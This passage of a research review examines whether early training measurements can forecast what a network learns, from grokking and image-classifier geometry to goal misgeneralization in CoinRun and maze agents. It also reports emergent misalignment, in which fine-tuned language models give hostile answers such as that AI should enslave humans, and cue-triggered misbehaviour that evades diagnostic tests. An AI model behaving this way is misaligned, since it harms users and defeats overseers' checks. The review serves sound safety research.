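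One of their tasks was modular addition, in which a small transformer adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 113. The network first memorizes the sums and later generalizes, a pattern called grokking, and some runs made this shift thousands of epochs earlier than others. Every run started in state 1 and reached a low loss in state 3. Runs that moved directly from state 1 to state 3 generalized soonest, while slower runs passed through state 2, or through state 5 and then state 2.

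The routes separated just after memorization. On the direct route, the L2 norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations. The slower routes began with a smaller fall (0.59) or a larger one (2.08). Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some successful runs skip it and runs that spend longer in it converge later.

### What the states predicted

They used linear regression to estimate each run's convergence time from the share of its checkpoints in each state. Convergence time is the step at which validation accuracy first passes a threshold (90 percent for modular addition). The table gives R², the share of the variation in convergence time that the regression accounts for.

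| Task | Change to the usual training setup | R² | Several routes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | None | 0.977 | Yes |
| Modular addition | Layer normalization and smaller batches | 0.514 | No |
| Finding 3 relevant bits among 40 | None | 0.961 | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 images | None | 0.094 | No |
| CIFAR-100 images | No batch normalization or residual connections | 0.905 | Yes |
| MNIST digits | None | 0.049 | No |

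These values do not measure forecasting accuracy, and Hu and colleagues say that they are not predicting convergence from earlier steps. The shares cover the whole run, including the part after convergence. Suppose every run lasts 10,000 steps and enters its last state when it converges. A run that converges at step 7,000 spends 30 percent of its time in that state, and a run that converges at step 4,000 spends 60 percent. The regression could then recover both convergence times perfectly, even if nothing before convergence predicted them.

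A real forecast would use only the route a run takes at the first fork. The altered CIFAR-100 network suggests that this could work. The 29 runs that took the fast route converged after 3,530 steps on average, and the 12 that took the slow route after 7,260. (One run can take both.) But the rescaling would have to change, because it uses a run's average over as many as 1,000 checkpoints, which isn't available near the start of training. The forecasts would also have to be scored on new seeds.

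Even a successful forecast of this kind would predict how soon a network generalizes, not which strategy it adopts. It would help predict the final behavior only if training stopped at a fixed step. For example, a network that would have generalized at epoch 12,000 is still only memorizing if training ends at epoch 10,000. In modular addition, the validation sums also come from the same distribution as the training sums, so accuracy on them does not distinguish between rules that both solve the task.

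Hu and colleagues suggest using the same regression for other outcomes, such as the gender bias that varies between pretraining seeds of BERT. A developer could also use it to predict the final generalization strategy. The states would then need labels from finished runs and a diagnostic set, so the method would lose its main practical advantage over comparisons with reference runs.

The maps may be more useful for judging a training setup. With layer normalization and smaller batches, models trained on modular addition converged about 30 times faster, and all runs followed the same route. Hu and colleagues therefore propose comparing a few seeds early in training to see whether a setup is sensitive to randomness. However, runs that learn at the same speed can adopt different strategies, as in the two-feature model.

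### The geometry of familiar images

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's internal responses to in-distribution inputs. It compares this approach to medicine, where doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease before anyone knew the mechanism.

They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as cats and airplanes. For each combination of architecture and optimizer, they tried four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three seeds, for 48 runs in total. The finished networks correctly classified more than 99 percent of the training images and 88 to 95 percent of the test images.

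To measure OOD performance, they froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on the output of its last internal layer. The classifier had to recognize the classes in another dataset, usually CIFAR-100, which has 100. Its accuracy measures how useful the network's existing features are for unfamiliar kinds of object.

The predictors describe the cloud of points that the images of one class form in that last layer. A simple one is the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a cloud fills:

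PR = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

where λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction of the cloud. If four directions each have a variance of 4, the ratio is 256/64 = 4. If the variances are 13, 1, 1 and 1, the total is the same but the ratio is only about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along one line.

The main predictor, effective dimension, gives more weight to the points that matter for telling classes apart. It comes from a theory about random projections. Projecting the clouds onto fewer dimensions makes them harder to separate with a flat boundary. N_crit is the smallest number of dimensions at which the boundary still exists at least half the time:

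N_crit = P × D_eff / (Ψ_eff × (1 + 1/R_eff²))

Here P is the number of classes, D_eff is the effective dimension and R_eff is the spread of a cloud relative to its center. The utility Ψ_eff lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds without making them easier to separate.

By this formula, a low effective dimension makes the training classes easier to separate, but the networks that had one did worse on new classes. Chou and colleagues attribute this to overspecialization. A network that represents all dogs almost identically can still tell dogs from cats, but it has discarded differences that could help it recognize other animals.

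The conference poster by Chou and colleagues gives the correlations with accuracy on CIFAR-100 for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent:

| Architecture | ID accuracy | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| VGG | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| MobileNet | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Over all 16 combinations of architecture, optimizer and OOD collection, the correlation ranged from 0.62 to 0.95 for effective dimension and from −0.96 to 0.76 for ID test accuracy. ID accuracy was therefore closely related to OOD accuracy in some combinations, but a forecaster could not have known in advance whether higher ID accuracy predicted higher or lower OOD accuracy.

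Geometry's advantage depended on the kind of OOD input. When Chou and colleagues tested the networks on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged pictures of the original ten classes, ID test accuracy was the best predictor, and the link with effective dimension did not hold.

### A test on downloaded models

Chou and colleagues then applied their finding to models they had not trained. PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights for each of 20 architectures, v1 and the newer v2, which always has higher ImageNet accuracy. They predicted that one set would do better on new tasks if both its effective dimension and its utility were clearly higher, and otherwise made no prediction. They checked the predictions on nine image datasets, including flowers, cars and skin lesions.

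The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 percent. Choosing the set with the higher ID accuracy was right in only 37 percent of comparisons, a figure that apparently covers all 20 architectures. Unlike most predictors in this field, this one was properly tested on unseen models.

The result is less impressive when compared with the base rate. In the published results for the same 126 comparisons, the older v1 weights did better 85 times, so always choosing v1 would have been right 67 percent of the time. The markers got seven more comparisons right, all from one architecture, Wide ResNet, for which they favored v2. Nobody would have known beforehand to prefer the older weights, and the markers indicated this from ImageNet pictures alone. But the 126 comparisons involve only 14 pairs of models, and the v1 and v2 weights come from different training recipes, so the markers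 may mostly have detected the recipe.

All these predictions are about how well a network will perform. Chou and colleagues interpret a low effective dimension as a sign of shortcuts, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them, but they leave establishing a rigorous link to future work. A linear classifier trained on new labels shows which information the features contain, but not whether the original network relied on the cow or the grass.

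### Why geometry failed in the city world

Some of the geometric summaries that barely correlated with OOD accuracy in the city world also measure how many dimensions internal states spread across, so the contrast with the image results needs an explanation.

One possible explanation is that the runs varied for different reasons. The 278 city models differed only in their seeds, while most of the variation between the image classifiers probably came from learning rate and weight decay. A measurement can correlate strongly with OOD accuracy across settings without correlating at all across seeds. Suppose that effective dimension averages 4 and OOD accuracy 70 percent with weak weight decay, and that the averages are 2 and 50 percent with strong weight decay. Within each setting, let dimension and accuracy vary independently across seeds, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 2 percentage points.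 The correlation is then 0.96 over all runs but zero within each setting. A developer could use the measurement to choose the weight decay but not the seed.

The tasks also differ in what helps a model succeed. A classifier that has to recognize new objects benefits from features it did not need before. The city task requires both groups of cities to be on a common map, and a model can use many dimensions while keeping the groups on separate maps. This may be why counting dimensions did not help, but it does not explain why cross-group decodability, which tests directly for a common map, was also a poor predictor.

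How the researchers measured success probably matters too. Chou and colleagues kept the features frozen, whereas ordinary fine-tuning in the city world changed all the weights. When they instead fine-tuned entire ImageNet models on flowers and cars, v1 and v2 ended at similar accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster at first. Measurements of a representation may therefore predict best when later training leaves it mostly intact, as regularized fine-tuning did in the city world.

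The existing experiments don't show how much each difference contributes. Training one image classifier from 50 different seeds, with a fixed learning rate and weight decay, would help separate their effects. If effective dimension still predicted accuracy on new classes, the source of variation would not be the main reason for the contrast.

### When to take the measurement

Chou and colleagues measured networks that had finished 200 epochs of training. Early in a run, a high effective dimension may only mean that the network has not learned much yet, because untrained networks also have a high effective dimension and generalize poorly. For this reason, they restrict their conclusion to networks with similar ID accuracy.

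*Information Structure in Mappings*, a doctoral thesis (Conklin, 2025), describes the opposite case, a measurement that was informative early but not later. In its experiments, one network (the sender) receives a simple meaning with a subject, a verb and an object, such as "Ollie loves Osgood". It sends a message of up to six characters to a second network, which has to reconstruct the meaning. The two networks invent their own code as they train. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses combinations of words chosen to differ strongly from those in training.

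One of Conklin's measures of the code, entanglement, is near 0 when the subject, verb and object each have their own positions in the message, and near 1 when they share the same positions. English has a little entanglement. "Went" expresses an action and the past tense together, while a regular form such as "goed" would express them in separate parts.

Conklin trained the smallest version of the networks with 20 seeds. At epoch 100, runs with less entangled codes had clearly higher OOD accuracy. By epoch 500, this relationship had disappeared. Conklin argues that every code had by then become regular enough for the task, so further regularity made no difference. A researcher who looked only at the finished networks could have concluded that entanglement and generalization were unrelated.

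With 20 seeds, a correlation weaker than about 0.44 is hard to distinguish from zero, so a modest link may have remained at epoch 500. The main analysis has more data because it combines measurements from 100 successive epochs. But it also gives each seed its own baseline, so it partly measures whether a run's accuracy rises as its own code becomes more regular, and this does not show which run will end up ahead.

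The experiment compares entanglement with OOD accuracy at about the same time, so it isn't a forecast either. A researcher could test a forecast by comparing entanglement at epoch 100 with accuracy at epoch 500. If the slower runs catch up, the early measurement would predict learning speed, like the routes in Hu and colleagues' maps, but would be little help in predicting the final result.

In-distribution accuracy during fine-tuning had a similar limit in the city world. It was most informative while runs still differed in how much they had learned. Effective dimension is easier to interpret after all runs have learned the task.

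A forecaster therefore has to choose when to measure each predictor. Trying 50 checkpoints and reporting the one with the highest correlation would make even a useless measurement look informative, just as choosing the best of many layers did for Wen and colleagues' random numbers. Choosing the time on one set of runs and scoring the forecasts on another guards against this.

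## Whether the method carries over to a system's goals

Forecasting requires labels, and a goal is harder to label than a sentence heuristic because it appears in a series of actions. Most research on competing goals uses reinforcement learning to train agents in mazes and simple games.

### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. The paper's best-known example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so the goals "get the coin" and "move right" both explained the agent's success.

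Each run trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps and took about 30 GPU-hours. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, while still avoiding obstacles. Randomizing the coin's position in 2 percent of the training levels made this failure much less common.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so the researchers measured how often an agent would have run into an invisible coin. Agents trained only with the coin at the end touched it somewhat more often than that, so they were not completely indifferent to it.

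The agent might also have been heading for the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The network's critic, the output that estimates future reward, behaved differently. It gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The network had therefore learned to substitute moving right for the coin when choosing actions, and being near the wall for the coin when estimating reward.

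Langosco and colleagues report that the agents behaved consistently across several seeds. That makes the finding more reliable, but it leaves nothing to forecast.

Later researchers produced coin-seeking agents by changing the training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to collect them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned the coin goal through further training on levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward information from those levels. A forecaster needs both goals to arise from the same training procedure.

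### Agents whose goal depends on the seed

That does happen in a simpler game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this experiment with small mazes and pure colors, which cut a training run from 40 GPU-hours to 40 minutes and let them train more than 1,000 agents.

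In their first experiment, they trained 100 agents that differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line and others the gem. Most agents still navigated well.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace the split to the agents receiving images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. An agent that relies on red barely detects a green line and goes for the gem, whereas one that relies on green detects both objects, and in that channel the green line looks just like its training target.

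Another 100 agents, trained on plain black backgrounds, had to choose between a red line and a green line. They split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Their preference between the two lines accounted for 56 percent of the variance in how they chose between a yellow gem and a red line, so the color channel explains much but not all of their behavior.

These agents may differ in what they can see rather than in what they want, but this matters less for a forecast because the two kinds of agent reliably go to different places. A more practical problem is that the agents that preferred the red line had lost some of their ability to navigate, unlike those that preferred the green line. A measurement that only detected skill could therefore appear to predict the goal.

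Some outcomes were too rare to forecast. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one combined good navigation with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether developers should look for early signs of such outliers in large models. Comparing an outlier with reference runs might show that it was unusual, but would not identify its goal, because probably no reference run would resemble it.

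### Why goals are harder to label

Each answer to a HANS item can be scored as right or wrong. In CoinRun, one step to the right is consistent with a goal of getting a coin further ahead, reaching the wall or simply moving right, so an observer has to watch whole episodes on levels where these goals lead to different places. The agent's early moves also determine which situations it meets later.

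An agent that misses the coin may also just have gotten stuck. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses this by measuring success at the suspected wrong goal as well as the intended one. In one of its games, agents collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. The test levels have at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys has probably learned to pursue keys for their own sake. The agents that did poorly at opening chests could still collect keys.

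Langosco and colleagues give a formal version of this check. It compares two explanations of an agent's path τ through the environment:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over candidate goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices d

A device is a fixed rule that links each observation to an action, without any goal. The η terms are the prior probabilities of each goal and each device. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment but p_agt is larger on average than p_dev.

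A test of the method in a grid world treated every square an agent could reach as a candidate goal. The method correctly classified a path to the goal's old location as goal-directed, and an agent that wandered at random until it met a memorized route as not goal-directed.

In larger environments, researchers cannot list every goal an agent might learn. If they had tested CoinRun agents only for "coin" and "right", they would have labeled a wall-seeking agent "right" until someone removed the wall. A forecast trained on such labels would be wrong in the same way, and further tests with the same two labels would not reveal the error.

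### Predicting goals from the training recipe

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to forecasting goals and testing the forecast. They trained 298 agents to find objects of a particular shape and color in mazes. Some agents had one target throughout, and others had a second target in a later stage. The researchers then had every agent choose between objects in 276 combinations, including colors and shapes it had not seen before.

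The choices were fairly consistent. When Brown and Young scored each object using three quarters of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs.

To predict these preferences from the training recipe alone, they simulated how training changes ten numbers, w, one for each color or shape. An object with features φ has the value

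v = φ · Sw

where the matrix S describes how easily agents learn each feature and which features they confuse. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed level by changing the numbers for its features.

Suppose S has no effect, all the numbers start at 0 and the fixed level is 2. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If the next target is a black cross, it already has a value of 1 from cross, so training adds 1 more, half to black and half to cross. Red is then worth 1, black 0.5 and cross 1.5. The agent will tend to choose a red ring over a black ring, although its latest training rewarded black. If it trained on the black cross first, it would tend to choose the black ring.

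Brown and Young saw the same effects in real agents. Early preferences persisted, and a feature shared by both targets became stronger and held back the new feature. They fitted S and a few other settings to agents trained in one stage, and the simulation then predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than any alternative they tried. However, a version of the simulation that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the variation.

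Unlike most of the other predictors, this method forecasts results for unseen recipes. But it uses no checkpoints or weights, and Brown and Young trained only one seed per recipe. The method would give the same prediction for every seed of a recipe, so it could not have distinguished Ramanauskas and Şimşek's red-channel agents from their green-channel ones.

### Broad changes after narrow fine-tuning

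Language models offer a different kind of test, because a short fine-tuning run can change how they behave on unrelated questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 percent of a set of ordinary questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did so, and neither did a model fine-tuned on secure code. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

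A December 2025 paper on "weird generalization" extended the idea to other cases where narrow training data changes broader behavior. Some fine-tuned models misbehave only when a particular cue appears in the prompt. If the diagnostic set lacked that cue, such a model would look normal, which is another way reference runs can be mislabeled.

Researchers have repeated these runs with several seeds. The original study, *Emergent misalignment* by Betley, Tan and colleagues, combined ten runs on insecure code and six for each comparison group. The 2026 paper also follows an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, across five seeds, testing it every ten training steps. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in their preference for misaligned answers after about 40 steps. Their coding performance appeared to diverge earlier.

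Those 40 steps separate runs trained on different data, which anyone who knows the data can already tell apart, so they do not show how early one could forecast a seed's outcome. The study gives the spread across the five seeds as a range and does not test whether a seed that is more misaligned early remains so.

The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* describes a sensitive behavioral test. It uses prompts for which a single word makes the answer harmless or harmful, such as advice to hire a "therapist" or a "hitman". Measuring the probability of each word can reveal a shift toward harmful answers before the model starts to write them.

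The amount of misalignment also varies with the training data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8 percent of the time, compared with 34.5 percent for risky financial advice and 27.3 percent for dangerous sports advice. Repeated runs on each dataset would be needed to tell how much of the difference comes from the seed.

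Emergent misalignment is not clearly a choice between goals. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behavior as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and a model that answers badly a fifth of the time is not competently pursuing a particular goal. Researchers can therefore use emergent misalignment to test whether early measurements predict a broad change in behavior, which would be a useful result, but a weaker one than predicting a goal.

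### Looking for an internal sign

An earlier study by Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp internal transition during this kind of fine-tuning. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained only a small added component, and at each step t compared its weights v with their values five steps earlier and later:

cosine similarity between (v_{t−5} − v_t) and (v_{t+5} − v_t)

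The value is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they reverse direction. During training on harmful financial advice, it jumped at about step 200. When Rao and colleagues then trained the model on safe advice, the misaligned answers soon disappeared, but the value made no comparable jump. They conclude that such transitions do not consistently accompany changes in behavior.

The rapid recovery itself was sensitive to answer length, a superficial property of the data. The safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the effect largely disappeared. Their results come mainly from one model and one dataset, so other models or datasets may have a more reliable signal. But even a reliable jump would only indicate when a run changes, so it couldn't be used to predict how the run will end.

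In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate schedule during fine-tuning to search for runs with different outcomes. They looked for pairs in which one run had a lower training loss than the other yet behaved better on unrelated questions. With only 24 test questions, the largest difference in behavior within such a pair was between 10 and 19 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more questions, it was at most about 4 points, so most of the apparent difference had come from the small test.

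In these experiments, runs that fitted the harmful data better generally became more misaligned. Zhang and colleagues found no clearly different second outcome, so there was no second group of runs to identify by basin. But they varied the learning-rate schedule, and training with many different seeds might still produce exceptions.

They also found that a model's internal activations before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation in how harmful its answers to different questions would become. These activations help predict which questions will get harmful answers, but not which runs will give them, because all seeds start from the same model, with identical activations.

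Rao et al. cite another candidate, a "toxic persona" feature that Wang et al. (2025) linked to emergent misalignment. A researcher could measure that feature in early checkpoints of many seeds and see whether it predicts their final rates of misaligned answers better than the word-probability test does.

### What a forecast of a goal would require

A limited search, with one query covering preprints from 2025 onward, found no published test of whether a run's position in weight space predicts the system's eventual goal. The closest work it found, *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026), predicts a network's final accuracy from a checkpoint's weights.

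A basin forecast of a goal would need at least two named goal hypotheses, a test that separates them, and a label for agents that fit none of them. It would also need reference runs for each goal, trained with the same recipe as the run being forecast. All runs should branch from one checkpoint, so that differences in the order of their units do not create barriers between them.

The forecast also has to work on new runs. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* sets aside some training configurations from a collection of 23,788 runs and uses them only for the final test. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* holds out each run in turn, a less demanding approach that suits small collections.

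In the telemetry study, most of the ability to predict final accuracy was already present after one pass through the data. If agents with one goal also tend to be more skilled, an early measurement of skill will look like a forecast of the goal. The convexity-gap clusters on QQP also differed in ordinary accuracy, which creates a similar problem. A convincing test would compare runs that perform equally well on familiar inputs.

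Fine-tuning is the most promising place to try the method on goals, because the runs share a starting point and a developer can repeat them many times. Early preferences also persisted in Brown and Young's agents, which is mildly encouraging because a goal that lasts is easier to forecast than one that later training replaces.

The case for using the method is weaker for large pretraining runs, which developers seldom repeat. Developers would have no reference runs for a dangerous goal unless they deliberately trained some models to have it. Those models would have seen different data from a new run, so the new run's distance from them might reflect the difference in data more than any difference in goals.

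In reinforcement learning, an agent's behavior shapes its training data, so two copies of an agent soon train on different data even if their games start out the same. Because their training losses are then not comparable, researchers need another way to measure a barrier between them.

### A proposed experiment

CoinRun could provide a first test. The design below is a proposal, and all the run counts and percentages in it are suggestions.

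The experimenters would first look for a training mixture in which different seeds produce agents with different goals. Agents consistently move right when the coin is always at the end of training levels, and usually go for the coin when 2 percent of those levels place it at random. Twenty runs each at 0.25, 0.5 and 1 percent would show whether some mixture produces both kinds of agent. If every agent trained on these intermediate mixtures went for the coin half the time, the experiment would need a different pair of goals.

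The experimenters would then train one agent until it could move around a level, and copy it at several checkpoints. Each copy would continue training with its own levels and random actions. The experimenters would pick the latest checkpoint from which copies still ended with different goals, and train 200 copies from it, 100 as reference runs and 100 as test runs. The 200 runs would take about 6,000 GPU-hours, at 30 GPU-hours each.

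The experimenters would label the finished agents by starting them in the middle of a level, with the coin on the left and the end wall on the right. Some levels would have a permeable wall, to separate agents that seek the wall from those that just move right. The experimenters would also make the coin invisible to measure how often an agent touches it by chance, and use ordinary levels to check that the agent can still play the game.

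At 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent of training, the experimenters would compare each test run with the reference runs at the same step. For each pair, they would measure the distance between the two sets of weights. They would also measure the average reward of agents whose weights lie on the straight line between the two, and treat a drop in reward along that line as the barrier. They would measure reward only on levels with the coin at the end, where all the goals earn the same reward, so that it would not directly reveal which goal a run had learned. Since the critic may have learned a different goal, they would also repeat the distance comparison without the critic's own weights.

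A run's position would have to predict its goal better than the base rate, its reward on ordinary levels, and a direct test of the same checkpoint with the coin moved. If the two goals were equally common, guessing would get at least 60 of the 100 test runs right about 3 percent of the time, so a result near 60 would be only modest evidence.

The maze game would be a good trial of the method. At 40 minutes each, 200 runs would take about 133 GPU-hours, and the split between red and green is already close to even. However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave each agent different initial weights. If those weights decide which color channel an agent uses, all the copies from a single checkpoint might use the same one. The experimenters would then have to start the runs from different initial weights and match the agents' units before comparing their weights.
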